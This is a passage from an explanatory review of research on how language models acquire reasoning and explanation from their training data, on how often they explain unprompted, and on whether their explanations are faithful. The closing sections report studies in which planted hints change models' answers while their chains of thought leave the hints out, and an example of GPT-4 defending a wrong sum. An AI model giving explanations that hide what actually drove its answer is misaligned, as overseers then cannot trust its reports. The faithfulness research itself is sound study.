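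The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from their shared pre-training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning tasks were two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving simple equations. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers calculated each document's influence on the whole response.

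The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. Answers to the reasoning questions appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although the sample contained some of the intermediate results the models needed, such as 7 − 4 = 3.

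The documents that most influenced the models' answers to reasoning questions often showed how to carry out the procedure. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from documents that apply them, rather than retrieving stored answers.

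Material from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, appeared about ten times as often as chance would predict among the most influential documents for reasoning. People explain things to one another there, which fits Kunz and Kuhlmann's hypothesis about explanations "in the wild". But Stack Exchange was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the models' responses less likely, so such text does not simply teach good reasoning.

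The sample was a small fraction of the pre-training data, and rare documents outside it could have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents were obviously relevant. The responses also came from instruction-tuned versions of the models, while the calculation covered only pre-training. Most importantly for the question of emergence, the models had been asked to think step by step, so the results show which documents shaped the steps but not which ones make a model write steps at all.

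### Two tokens that start a chain of thought

CoT-decoding showed that a different first token can lead a base model to reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang and colleagues looked for a single opening that would prompt reasoning on many problems and then traced its effect to the training text.

They took the 20 openings of one or two tokens that a base model was likeliest to write. For each opening, the model answered 30 problems 16 times, and the researchers chose the opening after which its answers agreed most often. They didn't need to know the correct answers. For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this procedure chose one token for a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". (The prompt's last sentence had no full stop, so the model often began by supplying one.)

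Prefilling these two tokens raised the base model's score from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 and from 45% to 86% on GSM8K. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning on answers scored 75% on MATH-500 without the prefilled tokens.

In one problem, 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the response began with "Answer", the model wrote 1002 and stopped. When it began with "Okay", the model restated the problem, worked through it and reached the correct answer, 1251.

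Ten random openings gave scores between 27% and 47%, so an unusual opening was not enough to produce the improvement. Length alone did not explain it either, since some openings led to responses that were twice as long but less accurate than those with no fixed opening. After "Okay", 97% of responses contained phrases associated with checking, such as "let me double-check", compared with 5% after "To".

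Reinforcement learning mostly made the base model more likely to produce this opening on its own, raising the probability from 14% to 65%. After the first two positions, the two models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

The reasoning was partly prompted, because the prompt told the model to solve the problem step by step. The base model often failed to do so without the two-token opening, which made it much more likely to follow the instruction.

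### Turning "Chicken" into a cue

"Okay" also opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test whether this association gave the word its effect, Wang and colleagues went back to the model as it stood at the end of pre-training. They repeated a shortened mid-training, of 10 billion tokens, on three versions of the same text:

- The *unedited* text was the developers' own mix.
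- In the *renamed* text, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere.
- The *redirected* text was the renamed text with one more change. In a collection of short questions and answers, "Okay," replaced the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500. Each fixed opening consisted of a full stop, a blank line and the word shown.

| Opening | Unedited | Renamed | Redirected |
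|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Both models were given a request to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10, followed by the word "Chicken". The model trained on unedited text continued with a different problem, about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on renamed text continued with "so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem. It still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so the word had kept its ordinary meaning and gained a second use at the start of a paragraph.

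The rise from 2.4% to 37.2% somewhat overstates what the new association added. Opening with "Chicken" led the unedited model away from the problem and lowered its score. The renamed model also did better than the unedited one when neither had a fixed opening, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. "Chicken" raised the renamed model's score by about 14 points from 23.3%, its score without a fixed opening, while "Okay" had raised the unedited model's score by about 18.

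These scores are low because the models had only a tenth of the usual mid-training and a tighter limit on response length. Wang and colleagues also made the renaming edit in the full 100 billion tokens. Accuracy with "Chicken" was then 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for an unedited model at the same stage, so the effect did not depend on the shortened training.

The redirected text shows that training can also break the link between a word and reasoning. After "Okay", this model wrote a new question, such as what the first step is in solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4, and answered that instead of the one in the prompt. It could still solve the original problems after "Chicken" or "Hmm", so the edit had changed what the model did after "Okay" rather than its ability to do mathematics.

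The researchers repeated the experiment with SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face. Reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the training stage they edited. Even so, changing about 1,500 occurrences of "Okay" raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When they increased the share of traces to 10% and made the same kind of edit, accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8%, about the same as after "Okay". A small amount of reasoning text can therefore create a cue, and a larger amount strengthens it.

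### "Think duck duck goose"

An instruction might work through the same kind of association. Wang and colleagues replaced every "step by step" in the mid-training text with "duck duck goose", a children's game, and trained Olmo 3 on the result. This time they changed the instruction in the prompt and didn't prefill any of the response.

With the instruction "Think duck duck goose", the unedited model scored 6.4% on MATH-500 and the edited model scored 16.5%. With "Think step by step", they scored 12.2% and 14.9%. For the edited model, the meaningless instruction was about as effective as the meaningful one.

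A phrase that describes nothing can have a similar effect to "Let's think step by step" if it appears near worked reasoning in training. Kojima and colleagues' result with "Let's think step by step" therefore doesn't show that the model follows the method the phrase seems to describe. But the experiment doesn't show that meaning is irrelevant either. "Think step by step" still worked after the researchers had removed it from mid-training, perhaps because pre-training had already taught the model what it meant. All of the scores in this test were also low, so the differences are only a few problems in a hundred.

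### What the model knew before mid-training

Supplying "Okay" still led the renamed model to reason, even though the word no longer appeared anywhere in the mid-training text. But the edit reduced the probability that the model would produce "Okay" itself after the full stop and blank line, from 15% to about one in two million.

An appendix to the study gives a likely reason. Wang and colleagues tested earlier versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. "Okay" already improved accuracy at the end of pre-training, and the advantage grew during mid-training. The smaller model's typical continuation also changed, from "Okay, so I'm not sure" before mid-training to "Okay, let's see" afterwards.

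"Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 reasoning traces that the researchers counted, yet in the unedited model it worked almost as well as "Okay", which opens more than 120,000. The model can hardly have learned the effect of "Hmm" from 13 traces. More likely, it had learned from ordinary text that people use both words when they think aloud, and mid-training then linked a new style of reasoning to all such words.

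Synthetic traces therefore seem to have strengthened an existing association. They can't be necessary for all reasoning by base models, because "Let's think step by step" worked on the largest PaLM in 2022, before developers commonly added traces from reasoning models to training data.

Some base models did not improve with any opening. For Llama-3.1-8B, none of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried raised accuracy above 2%. Worked examples in the prompt raised it to 18.7%, and adding an opening after them lowered it. The researchers suggest that models differ because their training data contained different amounts or kinds of reasoning text. That would fit the Olmo experiments, but the Llama result is weak evidence for it. With the main prompt, 94% of the model's responses contained no answer that the software could extract, so a formatting problem may have hidden whatever ability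 the model had.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only two or three points from the best openings because it already wrote out solutions and scored 63% without them.

### How much explanatory text a base model has seen

A base model can train on a great deal of explanation without seeing any annotated rationales for a given task. Olmo 3's developers, for example, kept collections of questions, answers and chats out of pre-training but added them in mid-training, partly to prepare the model for later stages. The table groups the 100 billion tokens of mid-training text by type, using figures from *Olmo 3*.

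| Type of text | Share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Web pages and academic documents | 32.4 |
| Code, about half of it rewritten by a model | 20.0 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Synthetic reasoning | 8.3 |
| Instructions and responses | 6.1 |

The 8.3% that is synthetic reasoning comes to about 3.3 million documents, many of them written by reasoning models such as QwQ. Most of the synthetic mathematics also consists of problems with solutions or discussions of them. But about 6% of the whole mix consists of multiple-choice questions that a model made from Reddit discussions, and each of these documents ends in a one-letter answer. The base model has thus seen many questions followed by reasoning and many followed by only an answer, which may be why its first tokens matter so much.

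Pre-training used about 6 trillion tokens, so the synthetic reasoning traces make up roughly one token in 700 across the two stages. SmolLM3's results suggest that a small share can be enough, particularly when it comes late in training.

Olmo 3's base model may not meet even the weakest condition, which rules out training on annotated rationales for the task being tested. Five per cent of its mid-training tokens come from Flan, and the full Flan Collection includes human rationales from e-SNLI and ECQA. Unless the developers' selection left these out, the base model had trained on annotated explanations of judgements before instruction tuning began. The same may be true of OLMo 2, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also lists Flan in the mid-training mix. Researchers who test such base models can't assume that the training data contained only ordinary prose.

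The developers' choice of web pages probably also increased the amount of explanation in the training data. They trained a classifier to recognise high-quality pages, using positive examples that included chatbot conversations and ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then dropped many low-scoring pages and repeated some of the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. This favoured pages that resemble explanations, although nobody added rationales at this stage.

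There seems to be no published count of how much pre-training text consists of explanations, though the tools for a partial count exist. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data for passages that match a model's response word for word. The system could count phrases such as "the reason is", but it would miss sentences that give a reason without such a phrase, such as "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time".

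In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages for four habits: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Checking results and changing approach were rare even in these documents. People usually publish finished solutions without the false starts, so a model has fewer chances to learn self-correction from ordinary web pages than to learn what a worked solution looks like.

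### Adding reasoning habits to the training text

Gandhi and colleagues also changed how often these habits appeared in a model's training data. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen had often checked its work and changed approach, while Llama had rarely done either.

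To find out whether the text could account for the difference, the researchers sorted mathematical web pages into a set that showed the four habits and a set that hardly showed them. A language model rewrote both sets in the same format, with a question, some thinking and an answer, to produce 8.3 million tokens each. The researchers then continued Llama's pre-training on one set or the other before applying reinforcement learning.

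Llama matched Qwen after training on the text with the reasoning habits, but after training on the other set it improved little more than the original Llama had. Both sets dealt with mathematics and had the same format and size, so the reasoning habits are the most likely cause of the difference. Together with the "Chicken" experiment, this is the best evidence that the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning determines how much it can gain from rewards.

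In another version of the experiment, Gandhi and colleagues briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers helped as much as correct ones. Solutions in which placeholder tokens replaced the reasoning did not help.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found something similar without reinforcement learning. They trained small base models on solutions to mathematical problems, written either by people or by a stronger model. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH-500 after training on the model-written solutions and 17% after training on the human ones. Model-written solutions that ended in a wrong answer also worked better than the human solutions. The human solutions became more useful when a model paraphrased them, which suggests that they had worked less well partly because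 their style was unfamiliar to the model being trained.

The correctness of the training examples still mattered on harder problems. When Chandra and colleagues trained three models on solutions to Countdown puzzles, the models solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles after training on correct examples, but only 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones.

These findings help to explain why models had so little need for annotated rationales. If models learn mainly the form of reasoning from such examples, carefully checked human solutions have less of an advantage over imperfect synthetic ones than their developers would expect. The findings also fit Wang, Min and colleagues' earlier result with faulty demonstrations, although those demonstrations were in the prompt and did not change the model's weights.

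### The missing experiment

Gandhi and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing what happens when reasoning text is missing, but much of that text remained. Llama was already fully pre-trained, and even the dataset without the four habits contained some thinking before each answer. Wang and colleagues changed words in the reasoning traces but did not remove the traces. No one seems to have published a model pre-trained from scratch on ordinary text with the explanations removed.

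Such an experiment could remove the text in stages. The first model would train without synthetic reasoning, which is easy to exclude because developers label it by source. The second would also train without worked solutions, textbooks and answers from question-and-answer sites. For the third, a classifier would also remove any remaining passage that gives a reason. At each stage, a control model would lose the same amount of other text on the same subjects. Textbooks and forum answers contain facts as well as reasons, so without these controls, a poor explanation might only show that the model had lost the facts it needed.

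If the third model alone failed to explain its answers, the ability would depend on the reasons found throughout everyday prose. If even the first model failed, synthetic reasoning would matter far more than the results with PaLM suggest. Prystawski and colleagues' experiments with artificial worlds make it plausible that even the third model could benefit from intermediate steps. Their models never wrote sentences, however, so the experiments can't show whether the third model would present those steps to a reader as reasons.

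The tests would also need people to rate the explanations, because the editing experiments measured only whether the model answered mathematics or programming problems correctly. As a first step, raters could compare how two versions of Olmo 3 continue "have fun because": the finished base model and the checkpoint from the end of pre-training, which was not trained on the mid-training reasoning data. The comparison would be imperfect because the pre-training pages run to the end of 2024 and include text from chatbots, but it would require no new training.

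## How often models explain when nobody asks

Researchers turned "Chicken" into a cue for reasoning, but they had to supply the word themselves. Other studies measured how often finished models explain or reason without such a cue. Kunz and Kuhlmann looked at explanations in GPT-4's answers to varied instructions, and two studies from late 2026 looked at written reasoning, mostly before an answer.

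### GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions

Kunz and Kuhlmann used the version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4. They went through the instructions in random order and kept those whose answers they thought could benefit from an explanation. They left out creative tasks, unclear requests and simple factual questions, such as who wrote *Harry Potter*. They stopped once they had 200 instructions, after discarding 500.

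Besides marking which outputs contained an explanation and which answers they would have explained to a friend, the three raters judged whether each explanation had four properties:

- *Selectivity*: it lists some of the factors behind the answer, as when someone defends eating less beef by mentioning methane from cattle but not deforestation.
- *Subjectivity*: it relies on personal or biased criteria.
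- *Illustration*: it includes examples or similar aids, such as dividing a pizza to show that 12 / 4 is 3.
- *Misleading content*: it argues for a wrong answer, for example.

On average, the raters found explanations in 64.3% of GPT-4's outputs and would have explained 62.5% of the answers themselves. The second figure varied a lot between raters, from 50.0% to 74.5%. The table counts the items on which at least two of the three raters said yes. (Seven instructions fitted none of the categories.)

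| Type of instruction | Items | GPT-4 explained | Raters would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lists | 92 | 80 | 78 |
| Mathematics | 26 | 19 | 11 |
| Programming | 27 | 17 | 12 |
| Text classification | 29 | 11 | 12 |
| Grammar and language | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| All | 200 | 137 | 125 |

GPT-4 and the raters did not always choose the same items to explain. The correlations between each rater's two judgements were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At these rates, GPT-4 and a rater would agree on about 54% of the items by chance, while a correlation of 0.58 corresponds to roughly 80% agreement. GPT-4 explained mathematics and code noticeably more often than the raters would have.

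The overall figure counts both steps in a calculation and reasons for a judgement as explanations. The hamburger question is closest to text classification, where GPT-4 explained only 11 of 29 answers, or 38%. (Kunz and Kuhlmann give 46%, but they seem to have divided by 24, the average length of these outputs in tokens.) So GPT-4 usually gave only a label on the kind of task for which researchers had once collected annotated rationales.

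Facts and lists account for more than half of the explained items. Without them, GPT-4 explained 57 of 108 answers, or 53%. What counts as an explanation in a list is also debatable. Asked to identify three people who had made significant contributions to robotics, GPT-4 described each person's work. The descriptions justify the choices, but many readers would expect them in such a list anyway.

A question about atoms is a clearer case. When asked whether all atoms of the same element have the same mass, GPT-4 answered that this is false. It then explained its judgement without being asked to, saying that atoms of one element can have different numbers of neutrons and so different masses.

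### Selective, illustrated and rarely subjective

Kunz and Kuhlmann give conflicting counts for the properties of the explanations. In the text, they report that at least two raters found selectivity in 61 explanations, illustration in 58, subjectivity in 8 and misleading content in 1. Their table lists 79, 86, 1 and 0. The published workshop version has the same mismatch.

The table is probably right, because its counts for facts and lists alone (64 selective and 63 illustrated explanations) already exceed the totals in the text. By the table's figures, 58% of the 137 explanations were selective and 63% contained illustrations.

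The count found no misleading explanations, but it missed at least one because it required two raters to spot an error independently. One instruction asked for a regular expression (a search pattern) to find words with three consonants and one vowel. GPT-4 wrote a pattern that finds only words with the vowel at the end, then explained that it would match "milk", "help" and "desk", none of which it matches. Only one of the three raters noticed the mistake, though the other two agreed once they learned of it.

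The instructions may also have been easy for GPT-4, because a language model had written them and they probably resembled familiar text. Kunz and Kuhlmann tried a less familiar sum, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54, which is about 0.742. The model answered 0.8117. When they asked it to explain, it wrote that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117, which is wrong at both steps. This is a single, prompted example, but it shows that a model can defend a wrong answer.

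### Does this point to pre-training?

Kunz and Kuhlmann interpret GPT-4's explanations as imitations of human ones, possibly constrained by instruction tuning and similar training. This interpretation is consistent with their hypothesis about explanations "in the wild".

The results fit this account, but they would also fit if GPT-4 had learned from contractors' sample responses or rankings to give selective reasons and include examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that subjective explanations were rare because developers discourage bias during tuning. If tuning can remove one property of explanations, it could also have strengthened the others.

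Outsiders can't compare GPT-4 before and after tuning to distinguish between these accounts, and Kunz and Kuhlmann call their use of a closed model a major limitation.

The researchers had selected items that suited an explanation, so the 64.3% rate also doesn't show how often GPT-4 explains in general. If GPT-4 explained none of the 500 discarded items, its rate over all 700 would be about 18%. The selection raised the raters' figure too, so the close match between 64.3% and 62.5% is weak evidence that the model had learned when people explain. The raters only predicted whether they would explain, and Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that it would be more natural to have people answer the questions and then count their explanations.

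### ChatGPT's unrequested arithmetic

In an earlier study, *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached almost the opposite conclusion about where the behaviour comes from. They gave ChatGPT questions without any added prompt and found that it wrote out its steps for most arithmetic problems. On GSM8K, it scored 75.8% with the question alone, 74.4% with "Let's think step by step" added, and 44.0% when the prompt ended with a phrase meant to elicit an immediate answer.

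By contrast, ChatGPT tended to answer immediately on a task about people who swap balls. It scored 27.7% with the bare question and 58.9% with the added sentence. Chen and colleagues argue that instruction tuning probably included arithmetic problems with a request for steps, and that ChatGPT memorised the request along with the problems. A general tendency to explain, learned from ordinary text, should not depend so much on the task.

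The comparison between ChatGPT and "GPT-3" is weaker than it seems, because the scores given for GPT-3 are the ones Kojima and colleagues reported for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning alone therefore can't explain the difference, though the content of the tuning data could. ChatGPT also seems to have reasoned unprompted about dates, since it scored 68.0% when given only the question and about 46% when it had to answer immediately.

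One of their examples does support them. In an apparently spontaneous rationale for a problem about a boxer's punches, ChatGPT repeated each calculation inside double angle brackets, as the human-written solutions in GSM8K do. ChatGPT had very likely seen such solutions, though possibly on web pages rather than in tuning data.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps for reasoning problems by default, and attributes this to post-training.

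### Asking for the answer alone

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how often models reason even when the prompt tells them not to. They tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and turned off any built-in reasoning mode. Each model answered every question in three ways:

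1. For the *chain-of-thought* answer, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
2. For the *requested* answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
3. For the *forced* answer, the researchers used the same request but also began the model's reply with the opening of an answer box. They then cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

Asked to divide 10 by 2/3, a Qwen model began its answer with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and used 84 tokens in total. When the researchers started the answer box for it, the model wrote "10 × 3/2", which the scoring software marked wrong because it accepted only a number.

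Ariel and colleagues define a model's *w* as the share of its requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. Measuring *w* requires only counting tokens, but long answers don't always contain reasoning. The researchers therefore used a language model to check 2,525 of the answers for at least one step towards the answer that was not stated in the question. Its labels matched those of two human raters on 84% and 85% of a sample, while the raters agreed with each other on 82%.

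The last column of the table is the product of the first two, which gives a rough estimate of the share of requested answers that contained reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Test | w, averaged over models | Long answers with reasoning | All answers with reasoning (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43 | 63 | 27 |
| MATH-500 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32 | 44 | 14 |
| HotpotQA | 37 | 20 | 7 |

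Short answers hardly ever contained reasoning, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. On HotpotQA, where the model combines facts from several Wikipedia passages, w is a poor guide because many correct answers are long names.

Most of the extra text came before the answer. When the researchers counted tokens only up to the end of the first answer box, the share of long responses on GSM8K fell only from 43.5% to 39.3%. The study is therefore mainly about chains of thought and provides little evidence about explanations that follow an answer.

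Across models, w ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. In a separate test of larger models, w did not rise consistently with size. It was 27% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 41% for one with 70 billion, but close to zero for a Mistral model with 675 billion.

Models also tended to write more when a question was harder, as measured by the percentage of the other models' forced answers to it that were wrong. On both mathematics tests, the odds of a long answer rose by a factor of 1.11 for every 10 percentage points of difficulty, or about 1.7 across 50 points. The models' disobedience therefore depended modestly on difficulty.

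### Instructions and examples

Ariel and colleagues then changed the sentence that asked for the final answer. On GSM8K, when the prompt did not mention working, w was 1.00, so nearly every answer was longer than 16 tokens. When the prompt told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances", w was still 0.33.

Five examples reduced written reasoning far more than any instruction did. When the prompt showed five GSM8K questions followed only by their answers, average w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, with a drop in 28 of the 29 models. Examples can therefore switch written reasoning off as well as on, as they seemed to do for Flan-PaLM.

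This side effect can make the examples look harmful. When the models could write at any length, the examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.67 points. When the researchers forced short answers both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples had helped the models somewhat to answer directly, but had also stopped them from reasoning.

Rewording the request also shows that the extra text improved the answers. Accuracy rose with w in every GSM8K model whose w changed by at least 0.2 across four versions of the request. The accuracy of forced answers barely changed, since the models had no room to reason under any wording.

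### Correcting the gain for Qwen4-Max

Researchers usually measure the benefit of a chain of thought by comparing a model's accuracy with and without it. If the model also reasons in the condition meant to exclude it, the difference understates the benefit.

Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F the accuracy of forced answers and R the accuracy of requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

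R = wC + (1 − w)F

and the gain over requested answers is

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues applied this to Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers. It gave long answers to 79% of the requests for an answer alone, so the formula predicts a gain over requested answers of

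16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points

The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. Nearly all of the difference between 16.0 and 2.7 therefore comes from reasoning that Qwen4-Max wrote despite instructions not to. The formula suits this model well because the judge read 80 of its long answers on two mathematics tests and found reasoning in all of them.

The assumption holds less well for other models. Pooled over the 29 models, long answers to MATH-500 questions were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. The correction did not help on HotpotQA.

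"Let's think step by step" may have raised Qwen4-Max's score by only 2.7 points because the model was already reasoning without it, so it would be wrong to conclude that written reasoning hardly helps. The large gain over forced answers may only mean that the researchers had prevented the model from reasoning, so it would also be wrong to conclude that it doesn't reason unless prompted.

To support the claim that a model does not reason unless prompted, researchers need to give it the bare question, let it answer freely, and read the reply. Short replies to a request for only the answer are not enough, because the model may just be following that instruction. Some of the 29 models had a w near zero under such a request, yet almost every reply was long when the prompt didn't mention working.

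The choice of comparison also affects claims that reasoning emerges with size. Ariel and colleagues studied eight series of models in which only the size differed. On MATH-500, the gain from a chain of thought over requested answers rose with size in seven of the eight series, but the gain over forced answers rose in only four. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gain over requested answers rose in six series and the gain over forced answers rose in all eight.

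### Yes-or-no questions

All of these tests favour problems that take several steps. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included simpler judgements. It tested six models, five with their built-in thinking mode off and one with it at its lowest setting, and asked for the final answer in a box. A language model judged whether the text before the answer contained an explicit step of inference, and agreed with human raters on 98.8% of a sample. The table shows the percentage of replies with such a step.

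| Type of question | Thinking mode off | Also told to give no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 |

The open-ended questions all came from GSM8K and MATH, so the differences could reflect the subject as well as the form of the answer. To separate the two, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms and tested one of the models, Qwen3-32B, on all three. The model reasoned in 87% of its replies to the multiple-choice versions, 90% when it had to produce the number itself, and 37% when it was asked whether a proposed number was correct.

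A yes-or-no format therefore makes models less likely to write out their reasoning. But 37% is far above the 5.2% for ordinary yes-or-no questions, so the subject matters too. For multiple choice and open-ended answers, the subject may matter more than the format, since the rewritten versions gave almost the same result.

Models also differ in how often they explain the same kind of judgement. On multiple-choice questions in the humanities, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 4% of its replies and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 83%. In science and mathematics, the figures were 60% and 84%. Whether a model gives reasons for a non-mathematical judgement seems to depend heavily on its training.

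Lei and colleagues also tried starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open box, without limiting what came next. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, most of the four models they tested this way wrote more reasoning after the answer than they had written before it when told to give no reasoning. Some of that increase may have come from dropping that instruction. Still, the models sometimes justified an answer they had been made to give first, and T5 had also learned to give its answer before its explanation on the hamburger question.

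### No base models

Ariel and colleagues studied 29 instruction-tuned models, and Lei and colleagues chose models with a built-in thinking mode, which developers add after pre-training. Neither study can therefore show whether the models already tended to reason unasked before tuning.

Mistral-7B provides some indirect evidence. In Wang and Zhou's experiments, its base version usually answered GSM8K questions immediately. Ariel and colleagues' panel included two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. When the models were given no instruction about showing their working, the panel's average w on GSM8K was 1.00, which is possible only if those two versions also gave long answers to most questions.

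This suggests that tuning made Mistral-7B explain its answers by default, which it had rarely done before. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different prompts and a long answer may not contain reasoning. It also covers only grade-school mathematics, for which tuning data often contained worked solutions. There is no comparable pair of results for judgements like the hamburger question.

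## Whether the explanations describe how the model decided

A model that explains itself often and convincingly may still misdescribe its own decisions. Most explanations in its training text give people's reasons for human choices, and none describe why this model preferred one answer to another. The model could learn from that text what a good reason for "have fun" sounds like without learning to report what led it to that answer. Narang and colleagues acknowledged that WT5 might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

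Drawing on earlier work by Sarkar, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model's explanation may not describe how it decided, because the model generates the explanation by the same process as its answer and has no information about that process. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to write what their readers want to hear.

Accurate explanations could still be likely, even though this argument shows that nothing guarantees them. The shared process might even make them more likely. If the word "hurriedly" pushes the model towards "indigestion" when it answers, the same weights might also make it more likely to mention hurrying when it explains. Researchers can test whether this happens by changing the input.

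### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, for example by giving every solved example the same answer letter. The biases changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought often left them out. Later researchers ran similar tests on newer models, including models trained to reason at length. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test as follows:

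1. A model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The researchers add a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, a second model judges whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint.

They used three kinds of hint. One was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and the last marked it with black squares. In their main experiment, they tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer failed to mention the hint. With metadata and black squares, almost all of them did. (The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels only 80% of the time, so these rates are approximate.)

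A chain of thought that omits a hint the model used is usually judged unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may only be incomplete, because any explanation in words has to leave something out. When they substituted three dots for chains of thought that omitted the hint, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% at the highest, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

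They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses with the hinted answer mentioned the hint. For the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for a Gemma model at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For the metadata and black-squares hints, extra samples made little difference.

The figure for Gemma could arise even if most responses didn't mention the hint. If each response had the same independent 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 would do so is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. At that rate, someone who read only one response would usually not learn about the professor.

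The two results don't conflict, because the test with three dots measures causal faithfulness and the hint test measures explanatory faithfulness. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write about greasy food, and that sentence leads it to answer "indigestion", then the reasoning helped to produce the answer. But a reader would not learn from it that the model would have chosen "have fun" without the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant, but the omission still matters to anyone who wants to know why the model decided as it did.

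### Predicting the model's next answer

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because capable models follow planted hints less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test checks for this and doesn't depend on tricking the model.

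Their questions were mostly yes-or-no judgements about real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. They paired each record with another that differed in at most two features. A second model, the predictor, saw the first record and the tested model's answer, then guessed its answer to the second record. It guessed once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the predictor's accuracy without and with the explanation, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

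NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose the predictor guesses 80 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 86 with them. It gains 6 correct answers out of the 20 it had missed, so the NSG is 6/20, or 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the predictor guessed every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative value would mean that they made the predictor less accurate.

Across 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These figures combine explanations given before the answer with those given after it, since the order was random. The researchers drew the same conclusions when they gave the predictors the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations.

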